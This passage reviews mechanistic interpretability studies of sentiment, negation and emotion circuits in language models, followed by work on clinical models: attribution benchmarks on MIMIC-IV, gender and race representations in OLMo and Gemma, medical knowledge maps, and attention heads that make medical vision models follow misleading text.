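Tigges and colleagues found more of this summarising in Pythia-2.8b. In one of their short stories, Carl hates parties, Jack loves parties, and both receive an invitation to a gala. A comma follows each preference, and the story ends with "Jack feels very". They compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. The most important heads at the end of the story attended to the repeated "Jack" or to "feels". At those two words, heads attended most to the comma after "Jack loves parties".

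The researchers then replaced the attention heads' value vectors at chosen positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept all attention weights fixed because otherwise the model could have attended less to the altered commas.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them. Sentences ending in full stops showed the same effect, which grew with distance. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no extra text followed the preferences, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

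Commas also mattered in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% and reduced the logit difference by 71%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much, but reduced the logit difference by 18%, only about a quarter as much. Removing random directions from all tokens changed both measures by less than 1%.

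### Why deleting a comma is a different experiment

A word-scoring method tests a comma by removing it from the text. If the model then stored its summary at a neighbouring word, the answer would barely change and the comma would score near zero. Patching keeps the comma and changes what the model stored there.

| Experiment | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the comma | The text, and everything computed from it | Whether the answer depends on having a comma |
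| Replace "loves" with "hates" | The word, and every later activation that depends on it | The word's total effect by all routes |
| Patch the values at the comma | What later heads read from the comma's position | Whether the model uses the information stored there |

The information at the comma came from the words before it, so a word score for "loves" includes both what heads read directly from "loves" and what they read from the comma. The score correctly indicates that "loves" is important, but it cannot show that the effect is split almost equally between the two routes.

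### SHAP scores for internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to internal features instead of words, using a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from the autoencoder's features, then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 small and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

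For the non-linear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. However, SHAP's importance scores correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and the signs of its scores did not reliably predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The design may explain part of the mismatch, because SHAP explained the added classifier while the interventions tested GPT-2 small itself, which may use other features.

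A second test used edits with a known effect on sentiment. When the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the features that had changed from the others with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may change many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

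### Word polarity and context in GPT-2's layers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) examines which of GPT-2 small's 12 layers detect a word's polarity and which adjust it for context. It patches layers rather than heads and measures the effect with a final-layer probe that classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy.

Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects at that word's position in layers 0 to 3, where the effects varied much less between sentences (0.038) than in later layers (0.356). For contextual changes such as negation and sarcasm, Hatua found that layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. This contradicted the hypothesis that context would matter most in the middle layers.

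The paper's detailed counts are inconsistent. It lists 14 contextual phenomena but reports results for 15. It gives the share that peak in layer 11 as both 57% and 53%, and it puts "conditional vs actual" among both the early and the late peaks. It also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the top three for 13 phenomena and that seven phenomena peak in layers 0 to 2, but these cannot both be true of the same measurements.

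Some of the "contextual" tests only replace one sentiment word with another, such as "incredible" with "abysmal". The effects of those replacements also peak in layer 11, while those of similar replacements in the first experiment peak in layer 0. This is probably because a word's polarity is still mostly at the word's own position early in the model and has reached the positions that determine the output by the last layers. Patching the residual stream just below the probe would give the probe nearly the same input as the other sentence, so the effect would be large no matter where the model had combined the words.

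The findings for layers 0 to 3 therefore fit a simple account in which polarity starts with individual words. The findings for layers 8 to 11 are weaker evidence that the model integrates context there, because context integrated earlier would also pass through those layers.

### Negation heads and a score with the wrong sign

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual heads that respond to negation. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and compared the probability of the same next word $t$ after each beginning:

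$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

They treat a negative score as success and a positive one as failure, which is backwards for ordinary factual statements. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after "The capital of France is" and 0.05 after "The capital of France is not". The model correctly makes "Paris" less likely after the negation, but its score is log 4, or about 1.4, which counts as a failure.

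On statements about capitals, GPT-2 small had an average score of 2.04, and Al Mofael and colleagues report a failure rate of 100%. However, that score means the negation typically made the target word almost eight times less likely. Still, a positive score doesn't prove that the model understood the negation, because "not" also changes which words fit grammatically.

Al Mofael and colleagues used the same score to search for heads. They patched activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one at the last token. The score rose most for heads in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. Zeroing the top heads in the negated run also raised the score, while zeroing random heads had little effect.

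The researchers interpret these increases as weaker sensitivity to negation. But both interventions change only the negated run, so a higher score means the target word became less likely after "not". If patching had made the negated run behave like the affirmative one, the score would have moved towards zero. The more natural reading is that the heads had been supporting the target word despite the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues raise a similar possibility, suggesting that the heads may encode a preference for affirmative statements and that removing them could help the model respect the negation.

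On xNot360, a set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, zeroing the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and patching in affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. This is better described as almost no effect than as the reversal the paper reports, because a score change of 0.007 means the target's typical probability changed by about 0.7%. The experiments therefore identify heads that affect one word's probability in the template sentences, but they don't establish a general negation circuit.

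### Correct negation overridden by later attention

Zhou and colleagues avoid this sign problem by comparing two answers. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", one answer fits the prompt as written and the other fits it without "not". Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifts the logit difference towards the answer that fits the negated prompt, even if the wrong answer still has the higher logit.

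If $y_+$ fits the affirmative prompt and $y_-$ the negated one, a pair counts as sensitive when

$$\underbrace{\log P(y_+ \mid \text{aff.}) - \log P(y_+ \mid \text{neg.})}_{\text{NES for } y_+} + \log P(y_- \mid \text{neg.}) - \log P(y_- \mid \text{aff.}) > 0$$

The first part is the score Al Mofael and colleagues use, but here a positive value counts as evidence that the model responded to the negation.

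The last column of the table shows accuracy on negated prompts when Zhou and colleagues stopped attention from moving information between words from a chosen layer onwards.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, late attention cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
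| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |

All six models respond to "not" in almost every case, but they still often give the wrong answer the higher logit. Cutting late attention helped all of them and left accuracy on affirmative prompts almost unchanged. The researchers chose the starting layer that gave the highest accuracy on these same prompts, so the gains on new prompts might be smaller. Even at its best, the intervention left about a third of the answers wrong.

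Zhou and colleagues cut attention in a few neighbouring layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B at a time to locate the two influences. Cuts around layer 14 lowered accuracy on negated prompts, cuts around layer 17 raised it, and cuts in much later layers had little effect. The attention that works against negation thus comes soon after the attention that supports it. They call the source of the opposing attention "shortcut attention heads", but each cut disabled every head in the affected layers, so these experiments don't identify which heads were responsible.

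The researchers also examined how the useful attention works. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly at the position of the negated word. Around layer 14, attention carries information about the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. When the researchers applied the logit lens to attention outputs, they found, for example, that "not gas" promoted "solid". In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer's top ten promoted words included one related to the negated phrase. The layers also suppressed words related to the original concept, but the researchers found this in only a little over 30% of examples. Both percentages depend on another language model's judgements of which words were related.

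A word score for "not" would show only the combined effect of these opposing influences. If the middle layers moved the answer one way and later attention moved it back, "not" could get a small score despite having a large effect inside the model.

### Why the studies find different layers

The studies disagree about location partly because they change different things and measure different outcomes.

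| Study | What the researchers changed | Outcome | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Single heads in GPT-2 small | Positive words minus negative words | Layers 6–11 |
| Hatua | Layers in GPT-2 small | Probe on the final layer | Layers 0–3 for words, mostly 8–11 for context |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | Single heads in GPT-2 small | Probability of one word | Layers 4–6 |
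| Zhou and colleagues | Attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B | One answer minus another | Layer 14 for negation, layer 17 against it |

The studies differ most in their tasks. Judging a film review requires the model to combine sentiment from several words, while completing "A bird cannot" requires it to predict one word after a negation. A head could matter for one task and have no effect on the other. Layer numbers also can't be compared directly across models, since layer 14 of 32 and layer 5 of 12 are both near the middle. The two negation studies point to components at similar relative depths, but they reach conflicting conclusions about what those components do.

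The results also depend on whether a layer or a single head is patched. Patching the residual stream in layer 10 can have a large effect even if no head in that layer contributes anything new. Patching a single head tests only that head's output and may miss a function that several heads share. The two negation studies also intervene at the last token, so their main experiments would miss a head that combines "not" with the next word at that word's position.

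The same change can have different effects on a last-layer probe, the probability of one word, and the difference between two answers. For example, a change that makes "fly" and "swim" equally less likely leaves the difference between them unchanged. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to change the same components on the same prompts and compare all three measures.

### Emotion circuits in larger models

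Later studies extend this work from positive and negative sentiment to particular emotions. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.2-3B writes replies in a style that expresses anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. Despite its title, the paper does not address whether the model has feelings.

They gave the model 480 descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply to each in six emotions. For every event, they subtracted the average activation across the emotions, which removed what the replies had in common and left a direction for each emotion. They then zeroed attention heads one at a time and measured how much the residual stream moved away from the emotion's direction. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by how closely its output matched that direction.

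Zeroing a few top-ranked heads or neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion signal on new events, and zeroing more reduced it only slightly further. Zeroing randomly chosen heads or neurons had almost no effect. This test shows that the top-ranked components contribute to the emotion direction, but it doesn't directly measure the emotion in the reply.

For each emotion, Wang and colleagues combined top-ranked heads and neurons from all layers into a circuit and added that emotion's typical activation to it. Without any instruction to express an emotion, the model gave replies that another language model judged to match the target in 99.65% of cases. The rate was about 99% with explicit instructions and 91.22% with a single direction added to the residual stream. For surprise, the circuit raised the success rate from 67.71% to 100%.

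The circuits shared many heads (an average overlap of 0.454) but few neurons (0.056). The researchers conclude that emotions share attention pathways but rely on MLP neurons that are more specific to each one. This is plausible, but there are far fewer heads than neurons to choose from, so some of the difference in overlap would arise by chance. The control experiment shows that adding a signal to these components is enough to produce an emotion, but it doesn't show that the model needs all of them when it normally expresses one.

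Results were less uniform in Qwen2.5-7B, where adding a direction to the residual stream produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time but each negative emotion less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions, but they did not test this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a different task, recognising an emotion in a text, and locates it mainly in the attention units of middle layers, which attend to emotionally important words. The study also changes the model's representations of how a person judges a situation. For example, increasing the person's represented responsibility for an event shifts the model's answer from sadness to guilt. This tests a specific idea about how the model reaches an emotion, which a list of important words could not do. Wang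 and colleagues object that the study's layer-by-layer interventions had unstable effects, which they take as a sign that emotion is spread across layers.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trains emotion probes on all 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and reuses their directions to steer the model. The probes use the residual stream averaged over all token positions, so the results can be used to compare layers, but they cannot show whether emotion is stored at emotional words or at tokens like commas, or which heads moved it.

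*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines several methods in models that process both images and text. It finds important layers by adding emotion directions, heads by activation patching, and neurons by following gradients back from the heads' keys. The evidence for the neurons is weaker because a gradient only estimates the effect of changing one.

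## Clinical models: explaining predictions and locating patient information

When a hospital's model predicts that a patient has a high risk of dying, the doctor may want to know which test results or diagnoses drove the prediction. Someone checking the model for bias may want to know where it represents the patient's race and whether that representation affects the prediction. Scores for each input's influence can help the doctor, but finding where the model represents race requires access to its activations.

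### Scoring patient records from MIMIC-IV

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. The models used diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between events to predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, the researchers trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

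This gives nine combinations of model and task. Chefer's method, which weights attention by gradients, works only on the six that include attention. Fan and colleagues explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored each method by

$$\text{comprehensiveness} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Higher scores are better. The table counts the combinations in which each method beat random scores and two of its competitors.

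| Method | Beat random scores | Beat LIME | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 0 of 9 |

LIME lost to random scores in three of nine cases. Sampling noise may explain part of this, because LIME was run with only 200 altered versions of each record instead of the default 5,000 for text. DeepLIFT's three losses to random scores all involved models with attention. GIM, which did well on language models, came first only once, on a model without attention, where its corrections barely apply. The counts also don't show the size of each win, and integrated gradients were usually close to the best method when they didn't come first.

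Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Fan and colleagues call this infeasible and recommend against both methods. But each patient would take about eight seconds with SHAP and under two with LIME, which a doctor looking at a single prediction could probably accept. The running time matters more to someone studying a whole patient population. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

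Some of the models predicted poorly. On length of stay, the transformer was right only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet and 58% for StageAttn. Chefer's method performed worst on this transformer, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's inadequate training. The ketoacidosis models were over 99% accurate, but mainly because the condition is rare. Their F1 scores, which depend on finding the actual cases, were between 0.06 and 0.17. A faithful explanation of such a model may describe how it reaches a bad prediction.

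Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention to recurrent models so that Chefer's method can be used to explain them. StageAttn roughly matched StageNet on mortality and length of stay, but its F1 score on ketoacidosis was lower (0.06 against 0.17). The benefit of adding attention would be better attribution scores for the patient's data. All six methods in the benchmark returned one score per input feature, so it contains no findings about heads or layers.

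### Patient gender in OLMo's MLP blocks

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, a language model with public weights, represents a patient's gender. When they asked the model to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it made the patient female 98% of the time, while about 64% of actual patients in US studies are female. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and about 76%.

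The search had three steps:

1. Run the model on "The patient is Male" and store each MLP block's output at the word "Male".
2. Run it on a request for a patient description, replacing one MLP block's output at one token with the stored output from the same layer.
3. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to write "Male".

If $p$ is the original probability of "Male" and $p_*$ the probability after patching, the score is

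$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

A rise from 0.10 to 0.55, for example, gives a score of 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible increase. The average score over six conditions that the model associates with women was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. For some conditions an earlier token worked better, such as a token in "rheumatoid" for rheumatoid arthritis.

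Ahsan and colleagues conclude that gender is highly localised, but inserting the "Male" activation at its normal size did not flip the patient's gender. They had to at least double it, and then every description of a patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis was of a man. The text stayed about as fluent as before, so the larger activation did not simply break the model. But this result shows what an unusually strong signal can do at layer 18, which is weaker evidence about what a signal of normal strength does there.

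One result in the paper's appendix did not require amplifying the patched activation. Only 8% of the colon cancer patients OLMo generated were female. When the researchers patched in the activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, the share rose to 96% without scaling and to 100% when the activation was doubled. This is better evidence than the results that required scaling that the model's own activations at layer 18 carry a usable gender signal.

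The signal also worked outside medicine. The researchers took the activation for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and patched it into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which the model had continued with "she". When they scaled the activation to five times its normal size, the pronoun changed to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences.

The study patched only MLP blocks in this search, so it could not have found gender information in an attention head. Heads must still be involved, because only they can carry information from "sclerosis" to the later position where the model generates "Male" or "Female", but the experiment does not identify which ones.

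### Race and the risk of depression

Of the patients OLMo generated, 74% of those with hepatitis B were Asian and 69% of those with sarcoidosis were Black, compared with about 21% and 38% in US studies. Race was harder to locate in the model than gender. Patching MLP blocks affected race at layer 4 and again at layers 18 to 20, but changing one layer had a weaker effect than it had for gender, even with scaling. The best results came from patching a layer together with the five layers on either side. Patching 11 layers at once can change the patient's race, but it doesn't show which of those layers the model relies on.

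Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether a patient's gender or race affects a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. To assign a gender or race without stating it, they patched in an activation from a sentence such as "The patient is Female" at twice its normal size.

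| Comparison | Difference in predicted risk, patched | Difference in predicted risk, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Black minus white | 8.25 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

The patched figures are averages over four wordings of the question, with standard deviations across wordings of 2.2 points for gender and 5.8 for race. The two methods give the same direction for both effects, but the size of the racial difference is uncertain.

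This experiment patched the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt. It shows that a demographic signal can change the model's answer, regardless of which component normally supplies that signal, so it doesn't test the claim about MLP blocks.

A second experiment used ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant over 500 lists, but each comparison used a single medical case, so the results may not apply to other cases.

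### A sparse feature for race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, followed this up by applying sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of two Gemma-2 models, at layer 12 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the autoencoder features active in the patient's discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

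In both models, the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. Alone, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance. It activated on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. A list of important words for one prediction would not have shown that the model groups these concepts together.

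The existing feature labels were often unsuitable for medical text. One feature labelled vehicle maintenance and repairs activated on heart valve replacements, and another labelled highway development activated on blood vessels and dialysis, probably because of words like "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels based on clinical notes.

Researchers strengthened the race feature to test whether it affects the models' answers, then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

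The feature also activates on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may suggest violence directly, although Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race. The experiment shows that the feature influences the judgement, but it can't separate the effect of race from that of the other concepts. For other tasks, they used a cleaner test, changing the stated race in an otherwise identical note. The models gave significantly different answers in all five combinations of model and task. Stating that the patient was Black raised the odds of "yes" against "no" by roughly 16% for cocaine abuse, 20% for gestational hypertension and 67% for uterine fibroids.

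They then tried to reduce the bias by setting the race feature to zero. This worked fairly well when the models wrote descriptions of imaginary patients:

| Condition | Black patients, original (%) | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes (%) | With the feature removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99 | 84 | 73 |

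Removing race-related features had little effect on real notes and pain-management cases. Removing all the features found, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, changed the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The racial gap was unchanged in three of five tests and shrank slightly in the other two. Removing features from five layers at once did not help. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

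Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic tasks. If so, a feature can help reveal an association even though removing it does little to correct the model's decisions.

### Layer maps of medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, tried to map where five models process age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and dosages. They combined four methods: checking how clearly each layer's activations group related prompts, measuring gradients for each layer's weights, removing whole layers, and activation patching. They conclude that the first half of Llama3.3-70B's 80 layers processes most medical knowledge.

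The detailed results are less clear-cut. The middle column of the table lists the reported intervals, and the last column lists the layer where clustering was clearest.

| Topic | Layers on the map | Layer with the clearest clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 | 58 |
| Drugs, by mechanism of action | 15–45 | 75 |
| Drugs, by medical specialty | 15–45 | 78 |

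The columns differ because the map uses the layers where clustering increases fastest, not those where it is strongest. For the other three methods, it uses the layers that score in the top quarter. Some layers will always be in the top quarter, even if the scores hardly differ, so this rule produces a location whether or not the knowledge is concentrated anywhere.

The four methods also used different prompts. For age, the clustering test used sentences like "He is 20 years old", the gradient test used a question about when someone legally becomes an adult, and the layer-removal test used one about how long people live. The patching test compared a 75-year-old with memory problems to a 5-year-old with the same complaint. If two methods disagree about age, the difference could come from the methods or the prompts.

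Patching also produced some implausible values. For dosages in Qwen-32B, the normalised effect at the best layer averaged 7.33, with a standard deviation of 12.29, even though a value of 1 means full recovery. This may have happened because some clean and corrupted runs barely differed.

For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the evidence pointed to the second half of the layers instead. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no known correct map to compare with their results. They recommend using the maps to choose layers for fine-tuning or removing bias, but the intervals cover up to half of a model and differ between models, so they are at best a starting point for that choice.

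In Llama's layer 37, the activations for ages up to 17 were clearly separate from those for 18 and over. This suggests that the model represents adulthood as well as age in years, which could matter to someone checking how it treats teenage patients. The researchers did not test whether this gap changes any of its medical answers.

In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) fed drug names to a Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters and used a probe on sparse features to predict whether each drug causes kidney injury, liver injury, heart attacks or gastrointestinal bleeding. With features from layer 9, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96. Layers 20 and 31 gave similar results, so the probe does not single out one layer.

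Only 46.6% of the features that the probe selected were related to science. One feature used to predict kidney injury was about footwear and ankles. Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that it reflects circulation problems, but with 131,072 features and only 399 drug–reaction pairs, some features may be predictive by chance. Drugs of the same class also tend to share side effects, so the probe could be detecting the class rather than the reaction. The researchers did not test whether changing any feature changed the model's answers.

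### Heads that follow misleading text

The most detailed evidence about heads in clinical models comes from systems that answer questions about medical images. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of error in these systems. In the first, misleading text overrides the image, as when a model detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray but answers that there is none because the text says the patient has no cough. In the second, the researchers cover the important part of the image, and the model still gives a definite answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

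For the first error, they measured the model's preference for the wrong answer $y^-$ over the right one $y^+$:

$$\delta = \log p(y^-) - \log p(y^+)$$

They ran each question with and without the misleading sentence. In the misleading run, they then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with those from the clean run to find which layers brought $\delta$ closest to its original value. Within those layers, they switched off heads one at a time and selected those whose removal reduced $\delta$ substantially with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

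The procedure selected six heads in Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, and ten in InternVL3.5 4B. The table shows how often several models followed the misleading sentence on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. The controls removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Position of the misleading sentence | Intact model (%) | Random heads removed (%) | Selected heads removed (%) |
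|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | Before the question | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.4 |
| Hulu-Med 4B | Just before the answer | 98.2 | 98.7 | 70.3 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Before the question | 21.7 | 24.0 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Just before the answer | 60.6 | 77.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Just before the answer | 58.0 | 58.2 | 34.0 |

The random controls make this much stronger evidence than a ranking by attention weights. Removing the selected heads helped in every case, while removing random heads had little effect or made the results worse. But when the sentence came just before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B still followed it 70% of the time without those selected heads, so other components must also carry its influence.

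The heads selected for the second error were in later layers than those for the first (31 to 35 in Hulu-Med 4B, compared with about 12 to 22). Zhu and colleagues call them "brake heads", but removing them makes the model reply "unknown" more often, so they seem to make it more likely to give an answer. On masked images from SLAKE, another medical question set, removing them raised the share of "unknown" answers in Hulu-Med 4B from 37.9% to 65.2%, while removing random heads raised it to 45.5%. In InternVL3.5 4B, removing the selected heads raised the share only from 22.6% to 32.3%.

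The two groups of heads did not overlap, and probes gave some further support for the first group's role. In Hulu-Med 4B, one probe detected the conflict between text and image from the model's activations, and a second predicted from activations a few layers later that the model would follow the text. After the researchers removed the selected heads, the first probe still worked but the second did much worse. The heads therefore seem to influence which source the model follows rather than whether it detects the conflict.

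The evidence that the edits are harmless is weaker than the paper suggests. It cites the low rate of right answers turning wrong as a sign that accuracy on ordinary questions was unaffected, but this rate appears to come from the questions with misleading text. In the first row of the table, 30.77% of answers changed from wrong to right and 0.51% from right to wrong, and the difference is exactly the 30.26-point fall in following the text. The selection step limited the harm to ordinary questions from removing each head alone, but removing six together could do more. For the brake heads, Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than 2.1 points on clean images.

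These tests also treat the text as wrong and the image as right, but a patient's history often contains information that an image can't show. A model that pays less attention to text might ignore correct sentences as well as misleading ones, so a safe intervention would need to pass tests with both kinds of text.

### Diagnostic heads and circuits

*Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) selects attention heads using only their attention weights. While the model writes a diagnosis, the method counts how often each head's largest attention weight falls on passages that annotators have linked to the cause of the illness. It then uses the highest-scoring heads in fine-tuning. The paper describes the scores as statistical associations and does not claim that these heads cause the diagnosis. Testing whether they do would require switching them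 off, as with BERT's grammatical heads.

A faster way to search for such heads is contextual decomposition, which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, adapted to transformers. The method splits a head's output $a$ into its average $\mu$ over reference texts and its departure from that average:

$$\beta = a - \mu, \qquad \gamma = \mu$$

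It carries both parts through the later layers and measures the size of the $\beta$ part relative to the $\gamma$ part when they reach another component. It adds the heads with the largest ratios to the circuit, then continues searching backwards from them. This takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours.

When the model multiplies two quantities, as attention does with queries and keys, there is more than one way to split the product between $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Suppose the query is 3 + 1 and the key is 1 + 2, with the $\beta$ part first in each. Their product is 12. The method counts only 3 × 1 = 3 as the head's contribution and assigns the other 9 to $\gamma$. But removing both $\beta$ parts would leave 1 × 2 = 2, so the product would fall by 10. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking heads, but it does not measure the effect of removing them. It also does not show whether a head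 helps or hinders the answer.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three standard tasks, including the sentences about Mary and John. It recovered manually identified circuits with an average AUROC of 0.97. None of the tasks is clinical, so these results don't show which heads a model uses to process a pathology report. But the method supports BERT-like models, so a researcher could apply it to a pathology report classifier and check the selected heads by ablation.

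Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a clinical circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku made of features rather than attention heads. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia.

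The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the attribution graph contained features for it. These features received their strongest input from pregnancy features, followed by blood pressure features, and activated features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. This result supports the claim that an unstated diagnosis influenced the answer.

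The graph can't show which heads brought the symptoms together, because it takes the attention weights as given. The case was also a textbook one. In another example, a man had swollen ankles and growing shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but the inputs to the acute coronary syndrome features were weak and unclear. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other.

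### What clinicians, auditors and developers could use

A clinician reviewing one prediction would probably benefit most from scores for the patient's own data. Knowing that gender affects layer 18 would not help much. But if the scores show that a mortality prediction depends heavily on an abnormal laboratory result, the clinician can check whether the result is correct and relevant. The MIMIC-IV benchmark supports using Chefer's method to compute these scores for models with attention, and integrated gradients for other models.

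An auditor needs evidence from many patients. The simplest test is to change the stated race or gender and compare the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. Sparse features can suggest what else to test, such as whether a mention of cocaine affects the model in the same way as a mention of race. Metzger and colleagues recommend using these features to audit a model after training, because the features cannot show that a recommendation is correct or safe. They also advise recording doctors' disagreements about what a feature means instead of taking the majority view.

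According to *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret outputs and oversee the system, but it does not require SHAP, heatmaps or any other particular technique. An auditor therefore can't treat the presence of an explanation tool as proof of compliance.

Developers can benefit most from findings about heads because they can change the model. The experiments on medical images give them specific heads to test. For racial bias, the evidence so far favours trying a plain instruction before removing sparse features, and checking that the instruction doesn't overcorrect.

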